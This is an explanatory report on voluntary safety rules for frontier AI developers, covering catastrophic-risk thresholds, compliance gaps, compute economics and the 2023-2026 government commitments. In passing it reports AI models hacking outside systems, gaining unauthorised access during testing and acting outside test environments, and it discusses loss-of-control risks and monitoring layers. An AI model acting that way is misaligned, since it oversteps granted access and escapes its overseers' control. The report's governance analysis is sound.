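# Voluntary rules for private AI developers: catastrophic risk, compliance and public-private partnership

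## What does it mean to govern catastrophic AI risk through voluntary rules?

A voluntary rule is a standard of conduct that a government sets or endorses but that no law requires a company to follow. Governments have relied heavily on such rules to try to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence (AI). Governments ask the companies that build the most capable systems to test those systems for dangerous abilities, secure them, and hold back a release if the danger is too great. A company that publicly agrees to do this makes a voluntary commitment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

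### Frontier developers and the disasters people fear

The rules are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The list of these companies changes because that level keeps rising. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

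Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable". Most have chosen the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher. These thresholds become outdated quickly. Sexton cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that at least 30 models had crossed the European threshold by June 2025 and that 357 may have done so by 2030. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which a count of training operations doesn't include. For its heaviest duties, California adds a second test, annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that these duties apply to about five to eight companies.

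Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

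The main biological worry is that AI reduces the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international expert consensus that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is having this effect. In 2025 several developers added extra safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop such a person.

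In cybersecurity, finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had models so good at both that they limited access to selected organisations, which could then patch their software first.

The third fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and no one has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. Later that year, OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. The episode was a failure of control, though it fell far short of a catastrophe.

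### Why private caution falls short

Most of the people such a disaster would hurt have no stake in the company and no say in its decisions. When one party's choice harms others in this way, economists call the harm an externality. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take less care than society as a whole would choose.

Suppose, for example, that two more months of testing would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would be worth $500 million to society on average (half a percent of $100 billion), so society would want it done. But if the company expects to bear only 4% of the damage itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, the testing is worth only $20 million to the company, which could decide against it without being reckless or dishonest. The delay would pay for itself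 only if the company expected to bear at least a fifth of the damage.

Liability law could in principle raise the company's share, but victims may struggle to trace an AI-related harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firms that build on its model, and the users. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares catastrophic risk, in some narrow ways, with irreversible environmental damage. Where that comparison holds, compensating victims afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing the harm.

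Competition makes matters worse, because a developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, described the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms". *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a related problem among investors, using an economic model in which an AI agent can divert some of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task. Each investor accounts for its own exposure to the resulting loss but treats the probability of that loss as given, so the market price of AI capacity reflects only part of the risk.

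Self-interest gives AI developers some reason for caution, but not enough. A large enough catastrophe would also harm the developer, its staff and its shareholders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines this case, in which the danger falls on every competitor, and distinguishes it from the textbook externality, in which outsiders bear all the harm. Even when the danger is shared, a company still ignores everyone else's losses when it decides how careful to be. It also cannot make itself safe by holding back alone, because it would give up profits while its rivals' models remained as dangerous as before.

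The externality argument implies that companies will take too few precautions, not that they will take none. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), otherwise a critical assessment, credits the leading AI laboratories with investing more in safety than any law required. The argument cannot show how large the shortfall is for a given company, because that depends on what the company stands to gain or lose by following a particular rule.

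### From self-regulation to law

Governments have often asked AI developers to limit catastrophic risk voluntarily instead of binding them by law, partly because they know less than the companies do. A developer knows what data it trained on, which safety problems arose, and how the model did in internal tests, and it keeps much of this private. Another reason is that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

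The available arrangements differ in who writes the rules and what happens to a company that breaks them. Under pure self-regulation, the industry writes its own rules, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes enforcement as working through reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. The most detailed product of this approach is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks rely heavily on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, then the developer will tighten security, restrict how it deploys the model and monitor use in real time. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

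A government can also draft or endorse a promise for companies to sign. The White House obtained a set of commitments in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced another, from 16 companies, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 accord), which President Trump called "morally binding". Or a government may simply make a request. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), asked AI companies for early access to their models.

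*Beyond Training* classes the 2023 commitments as self-regulation, which seems right as far as enforcement goes. But government involvement gives the public one text against which to judge several companies, and it can carry the threat of binding law if voluntary rules fail. The 2026 accord, for instance, refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

People disagree about how strongly voluntary commitments bind companies. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written after the Seoul summit, argued that companies can break them without serious repercussions and that profit motives will weaken them. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that this was too simple. The reader argued that a company that drops a commitment looks untrustworthy to its employees and to regulators, and may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders if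 it used the commitment to sell a product or reassure investors. The reader added that procedures are hard to remove once a large organisation has built teams around them, but agreed that binding legislation would be much stronger. Both sides can be right, since breaking a voluntary commitment can have serious consequences even though no law requires a company to keep it.

Some voluntary codes are designed to help companies comply with binding law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, is meant to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. A company that declines to sign the code doesn't have to follow its methods, but must still meet its obligations under the Act.

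Binding law is at the far end of the spectrum, though even there companies may write much of what they must follow. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The legislature said it acted because developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

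Voluntary rules and law can work together. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) assumes that self-regulation will not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and examines how specific requirements should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. On that view, a voluntary standard can supply the technical detail for a legal duty, and choosing between voluntary rules and law is partly a matter of deciding which details to put in each.

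### What each side brings to a partnership

In a public-private partnership, government and companies share the work of setting, carrying out or checking rules. This is most useful where neither could do the job alone, as with nuclear weapons. Much of the information needed to tell whether a chatbot's answer about them is dangerous is secret, which makes the risk "challenging for a private company acting alone", according to a press release quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

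Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The agency spent a year red-teaming (probing a system for weaknesses as an adversary would) and produced a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in tests and raised no false alarms. The test prompts were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a determined person who words questions to avoid detection. Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that early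 data from real conversations is encouraging, and says it will share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In tests before release, companies mainly contribute access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials examine new models before the public gets them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses the risks to cybersecurity and national security. The companies still decide whether to release their models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that voluntary commitments leave no institution able to compel a laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a model.

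### The compliance gap and its four forms

The compliance gap is the difference between what a voluntary rule prescribes and what companies do. It is measured against the rule rather than a company's own promises, so a gap can exist even when no company has broken a promise. The gap takes four forms.

**Not signing.** *A developer trains a model as powerful as any of its rivals' but declines to join their pledge to let a government institute test such models before release.* A refusal is easy to spot because lists of signatories are usually public, but it is hard to fix by improving the pledge. *Beyond Training* describes voluntary governance as a floor "that binds only the signatories". One absent company can matter a good deal when there are fewer than ten in the field, particularly if the others fear losing business to it.

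**A developer can sign a text too vague to break.** For example, it promises "appropriate" testing, spends one afternoon on it, and truthfully announces that it has kept its promise. Its conduct falls short of the rule's purpose, but the wording gives no way to measure the shortfall. Real frameworks vary in how they define their danger thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues note that they typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation or nuclear power.

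A developer may sign a commitment and then break it, for example by promising outside testers thirty days with each new model and giving them three. This is often the hardest form of non-compliance to detect, because the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance.

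**Performing and later withdrawing.** *A developer tests every model as promised for two years, then deletes the promise from its framework the week a rival launches a better product.* The developer may have acted within its rights, since developers can revise voluntary commitments on their own, but the protection disappears when competition makes it most valuable. Even SB 53 lets large developers amend their frameworks, though it requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

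## Why is frontier AI research mostly in private companies?

Private companies train nearly all of the most capable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities made one. Most of the rest were joint projects between companies and universities. The counts come from Epoch AI's hand-compiled list of models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance, so they describe leading models rather than every model released.

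Less than a decade ago, government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading AI supercomputers, such as Summit in the United States. Epoch AI found that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew by about 1.8 times a year over that period, and private capacity by 2.7 times. The sample covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, though Pilz and Rahman, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, consider it broadly representative.

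### The cost of computing power

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, often over months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a run cost between $10 million and $100 million, counting only the part of the chips' value that the run used up. Building the whole chip cluster typically cost about ten times as much as the run. Those figures are now old, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the cost of the leading machines was doubling roughly every year. Newer figures are hard to get because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models.

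Staying at the frontier also costs more than a single training run, since a laboratory runs many experiments for each model it releases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing went to research and training, and the rest to running finished models for users. If that split held in 2026, research and training would cost about $25 billion.

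Public programmes are much smaller than private ones. The EU plans five "AI gigafactories" for training and running frontier models. interface, a European think tank, describes a €20 billion fund that would cover about a third of each site's capital costs. Each site would have computing power equal to at least 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, for a total of at least 500,000 across the five sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it tracks, was using about 615,000.

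A government with enough money could probably get the chips, since Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing capacity still goes to users other than the top laboratories. But it would be dealing with the same industry, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

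### Where the money comes from

Private investors have paid these costs because they expect large profits. AI Index figures reported by Quartz put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes government funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. A state can evidently finance AI on a large scale and still leave companies to build it.

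Anthropic shows how much a single developer can raise. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. The next month it offered 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The offering totaled about $81 billion, the largest on record, though Anthropic may have received less because the prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day.

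Much of this money is already committed. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* that Anthropic has more than $500 billion in computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Many of the contracts require payment regardless of how much capacity the company uses. This matters for voluntary rules because a developer that delays a model for safety reasons still has to pay for the chips.

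Some of the cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing also invest in them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on computing from each of them. These deals give the cloud companies a customer and Anthropic a source of cash, whereas a public laboratory would have to get its money from a legislature.

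### Staff, data and revenue

Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker each month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The share offering was worth far more to them than their salaries. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reported that it would leave the average employee with over $40 million and at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. Public agencies can't match this because civil service pay is far lower and they have no shares to give.

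Data is a weaker explanation for private dominance, at least so far. Much of the text that developers use for training comes from the public web, which a university can also collect. That may change if the supply runs short. Stanford HAI cites projections from Epoch AI that developers could exhaust human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and finds no definitive evidence that AI-generated text can fully replace it in the main stage of training. A company with hundreds of millions of users would then have an advantage, if it can learn from their conversations. But developers can also get more from the data they have by selecting it carefully. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched a model almost 90 times its size on several benchmarks, mostly because its makers removed duplicates and poor material from the training data.

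Revenue keeps the leading companies ahead. A better model brings in customers, whose payments help to buy the computing power for the next one. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors had to fund the company through its early years. Alongside the 2025 results, Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports $7.33 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure, well above that year's revenue. In the first half of 2026, however, operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

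A university that publishes its methods and gives its models away doesn't earn income from them. It can still make important discoveries, but companies are better placed to apply them at full scale.

### What governments know, and what only they know

Because the research happens inside companies, governments often learn about a danger from the companies they may want to restrain. Until recently, Belfield notes, officials heard about a new cutting-edge model when its developer announced it, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them. They had no systematic way to spot dangerous abilities in advance. Outside researchers can fill only part of the gap. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder to audit the models or confirm claims about their safety. Estimates of companies' computing power are also uncertain,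 with Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind running from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

A company can benefit from this without lying. It decides which tests to run and when to share the results, and officials who want a second opinion have few places to get one.

Financial law makes some information public. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. It also warned that using AI to speed up research could make models' abilities advance faster than safety measures. But a prospectus is written for investors and published when a company wants to sell shares, which may be long after officials needed the information.

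Governments could close more of the gap by testing models themselves, but that takes staff whom the developers also want to hire. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Money isn't their only motive, though. Anthropic warned investors that employees, many of whom joined because of its safety mission, might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. An agency with a serious safety mission might persuade some of them to join, even if they had to give up a lot of money.

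Governments have knowledge that companies can't buy. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration depended on weapons expertise that the state keeps secret. Governments also know far more about espionage. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND to describe how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. In 2024 no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Keeping out a determined foreign state takes level four or five.

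Companies are unlikely to reach the top levels of security alone. Staff might have to work in windowless secure rooms, leave their phones outside, and answer intrusive questions about their finances and private lives. Those conditions would slow research and drive some people to rival firms. Some measures could also be illegal without government involvement. In the United States, for instance, a private employer generally can't turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it to.

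How much a government depends on companies for information therefore varies with the type of risk. Officials may know more than any developer about nuclear weapons and foreign spies. But most of the evidence about loss of control comes from experiments inside the companies, and classified information can't replace access to those experiments.

### A public laboratory

Governments could reduce this dependence by training frontier models themselves. A common proposal is a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. European governments pooled their money to create CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. A public AI laboratory would have no shareholders, and it could delay a model without losing customers. It would also give officials first-hand knowledge of how frontier systems behave.

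Much of the case against it rests on the figures above. Even the EU's planned gigafactories, which would supply computing power rather than a full research laboratory, would start well behind the largest developers. Belfield also expects public purchasing to be slow. By the time governments had agreed on a project, companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the project would have to reserve the next one. If a single government controlled the laboratory, it could also misuse the technology against its own citizens, and rival states might race to catch up.

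A smaller public laboratory could avoid most of the expense by staying behind the frontier. The OLMo result suggests that such a laboratory could do valuable research, but its work wouldn't show officials what the most capable private models can do.

### Nationalisation

A government that took over the existing companies would not have to catch up with them. Nationalisation would also allow the strictest security, and Belfield argues that a state project would have to consider wider harms that a company can ignore. But in 2024 he thought nationalisation very unlikely, because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition. The price has since risen, and Anthropic alone would have cost about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

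Buying shares on the open market would not give a government control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. A government could override such arrangements by law, but it couldn't make the researchers stay. Belfield adds that the US government has had little interest in or experience of large nationalisations for decades.

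Secrecy is another risk of nationalising AI research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid part of its funding from Congress and even the vice-president, and there was no public debate about using the bomb. A nationalised AI programme might be just as secretive, in which case voters would know no more about it than they do about private AI companies.

### A US-led allied partnership

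Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private contractor led the work while allied governments shared the costs and received different levels of access. The United States would host the computing cluster, run its security and probably make the final decisions. Allies would contribute money, talent and parts of the chip supply chain, and companies would contribute expertise in return for a chance to profit.

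He ranks this partnership against private development and a project run by one country, with 1 as the best score:

| Aim | Private companies | One country | Allied partnership |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public acceptance as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Thorough testing before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoiding violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Preventing misuse by those in charge | 2 | 3 | 1 |
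| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores are high because several governments would have to agree to a risky step, and allies and companies could withdraw if they objected. Having so many participants would also make it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret, which might reassure rival states. But more participants also means more chances for spies. Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project as a British citizen. Allies could also end up paying for a system they have little say over, and the F-35 itself became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

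These scores are Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate. One of his main arguments has weakened since he wrote. He expected that clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", and thought that a trillion-dollar one would probably need a state. Investors have been more willing to fund AI than he expected, and Epoch AI now puts the world's spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year. Governments may still want a joint project for safety or fairness, but companies need their money less.

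The expected safety gains also depend on ending competition between AI projects. Belfield's plan begins with an agreement and a pilot, then expands if the pilot succeeds. The remaining private and national projects would join only in the fourth of its five phases, perhaps because chipmakers would by then sell their best chips only to the partnership. He expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. In the meantime, private developers would keep training frontier models alongside the partnership, with the same commercial reasons to hurry.

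## What have governments asked AI companies to do voluntarily?

Governments have mostly asked AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, and let outsiders see some of the results. The main requests are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced in Seoul in May 2024, a US executive order of June 2026, and the 2026 accord. The United Kingdom added the Dumfries House Principles, which are also voluntary, in December 2026.

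Governments also make statements too general for a company to comply with or break. For example, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone.

How much a voluntary rule demands depends on whether the duty is specific, whether it has a date, who checks, and what follows a breach. A promise to "invest in security" is too vague to test, because a company that spends anything at all has arguably kept it. A promise to publish a security policy by 1 March is much better, since anyone can look for the policy on 2 March. The four instruments from 2023 to September 2026 compare as follows:

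| Instrument | Is the duty specific? | Does it have a date? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | In places, such as a public report on each major new model | No deadlines | Nobody in particular | No stated penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes on what a safety framework must cover, but companies set their own danger thresholds | Yes, the French summit of February 2025 | Companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | No stated penalty |
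| US executive order, June 2026 | Early access to new models, with the details in an unpublished framework | Before release, with no published timetable | Government officials | No published penalty |
| 2026 accord, September 2026 | Four layers of control, with no common standard for them | None at signing, but companies agreed dates in December | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | No penalty, though Trump calls it "morally binding" |

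### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden's White House announced the first set of commitments about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in 2024. They made eight promises:

1. Have internal and external red teams test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.
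2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Invest in cybersecurity and in protection against disloyal insiders, to keep unreleased model weights safe.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying rewards.
5. Give people a way to tell whether audio or images came from AI, such as a watermark.
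6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and what people should not use them for.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The promise to report publicly is the easiest for an outsider to check. Companies promised a report for every significant new public release, which should describe their safety tests and the limits they found, so anyone can notice when a report is missing. The promise on security includes some specific measures, such as restricting model weights to staff who need them for their jobs, but only the company can see whether it takes them. The promise to work on society's greatest challenges hardly restrains companies, since they would probably sell AI for medical research without it.

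It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of the time. If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every major model released since then. But if the frontier moves as new models are released, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader might never have to test anything.

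The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. No one was assigned to check whether they did. Outside experts would help look for flaws in the models, a practice called red-teaming, but they had no mandate to check whether the companies were keeping their other commitments.

The text included no penalty either. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, could act against a company that advertised a commitment and ignored it, just as it could against any company that advertised falsely.

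### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments deal only with severe risks but are more demanding about them. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The signatories came from many more countries than the White House group and included Mistral from France, Zhipu AI from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

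Each company agreed to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Its framework should define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. The company should explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

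The White House commitments contain no such stopping point. Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". One developer might refuse to release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, while another might hold back only a model that could help an expert invent a new one. Both would comply, although the second would accept far more danger.

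The fixed date was an improvement because anyone could check which companies had published a framework when the French summit opened. It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework afterwards. Signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets of disproportionate value. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and checking compliance, so a company could meet this commitment by answering that no outsiders take part.

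As in 2023, the text sets no penalty. A government would have needed some other legal power to do more than criticise a signatory, and the signatories were spread across several jurisdictions.

### The executive order of June 2026

The next major American request came from President Trump. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, notes that in January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced models. Klare sees a more cautious approach in two directives from June 2026, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum issued four days later.

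Hacking was the main reason for the change. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had formidable cyber abilities. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in its summary of the order, warned that AI models can find unknown flaws in software, write working code to exploit them, and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help.

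Trump's order asked developers to let the government review new models before release. Some companies already did this. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute test their major models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The order also told officials to write a voluntary framework for all developers of "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress describes as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

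Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how long before release a company should hand over a model, what officials test, or what they expect a company to do if they find a serious danger. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has complied.

In September a coalition of organisations asked the administration to release the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the coalition argued that Congress needed the framework as it considered how to put guardrails on frontier AI into law, and that the public must be able to oversee the government when it reviews private companies' models. Officials have a good reason to keep some test questions secret, because a list of dangerous questions could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't justify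 withholding the timetable or the names of the companies taking part.

Unlike either earlier instrument, pre-release review has government staff do the checking. During the same period, the administration also used a much stronger power. In June it applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and forced the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress calls this unprecedented. Export controls are binding law, and these were not a penalty for breaking a voluntary rule, but a developer deciding whether to share its next model would have known that the same government could take a product off the market.

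### How the accord came about

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the 2026 accord. The idea came out of a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives this account from reporting by Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before technology executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

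The process took about a week. Companies can agree quickly on a text that one of them has written, partly because the author is unlikely to propose something the others would find very burdensome. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

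Trump posted the accord on his social network, Truth Social, that evening. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. In this field, the term usually refers to a machine that surpasses all human abilities.

### Four layers of control

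The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
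- **An internal team** checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company acts on them.

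Suppose a model learns during training how to break into other companies' computers. The controls should detect this. If they fail, the internal team should notice the gap in the monitoring, and if it doesn't, the external auditor might. The board committee should then hear about the problem from someone who doesn't run the controls, which makes it harder for managers to ignore. Banks organise their risk management in a similar way.

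The accord is stricter about checking than the earlier commitments, which let a signatory answer that no outsiders took part. But it is weaker on when to stop, because it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks stay above a threshold. A company could set up all four layers, receive an alarming report from its auditor, and then disagree with the auditor about what counts as fixing the problem.

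One duty, that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, concerns results as well as procedures. A hospital that finds an AI agent in its network can tell that something has gone wrong without seeing the developer's internal documents. The duty was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently reported models acting outside their test environments.

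The signatories also promised to meet regularly to discuss what good safety practice should be. Signatories of the 2023 White House commitments made a similar promise, agreeing to create or join a forum for developing shared standards. More than three years later, the companies still had no common standard for auditors to apply under the accord.

### Who signed, and what "morally binding" means

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Musk's company as xAI, while The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) lists it as SpaceX. Both refer to the same signatory, because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

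In Sexton's count from May 2026, seven developers had a frontier model. The five American ones all signed the accord, but Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not.

Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable American companies that did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Both companies had joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. They train their own models and supply much of the computing capacity that other developers rent. The accord would not apply to a frontier model built by either company.

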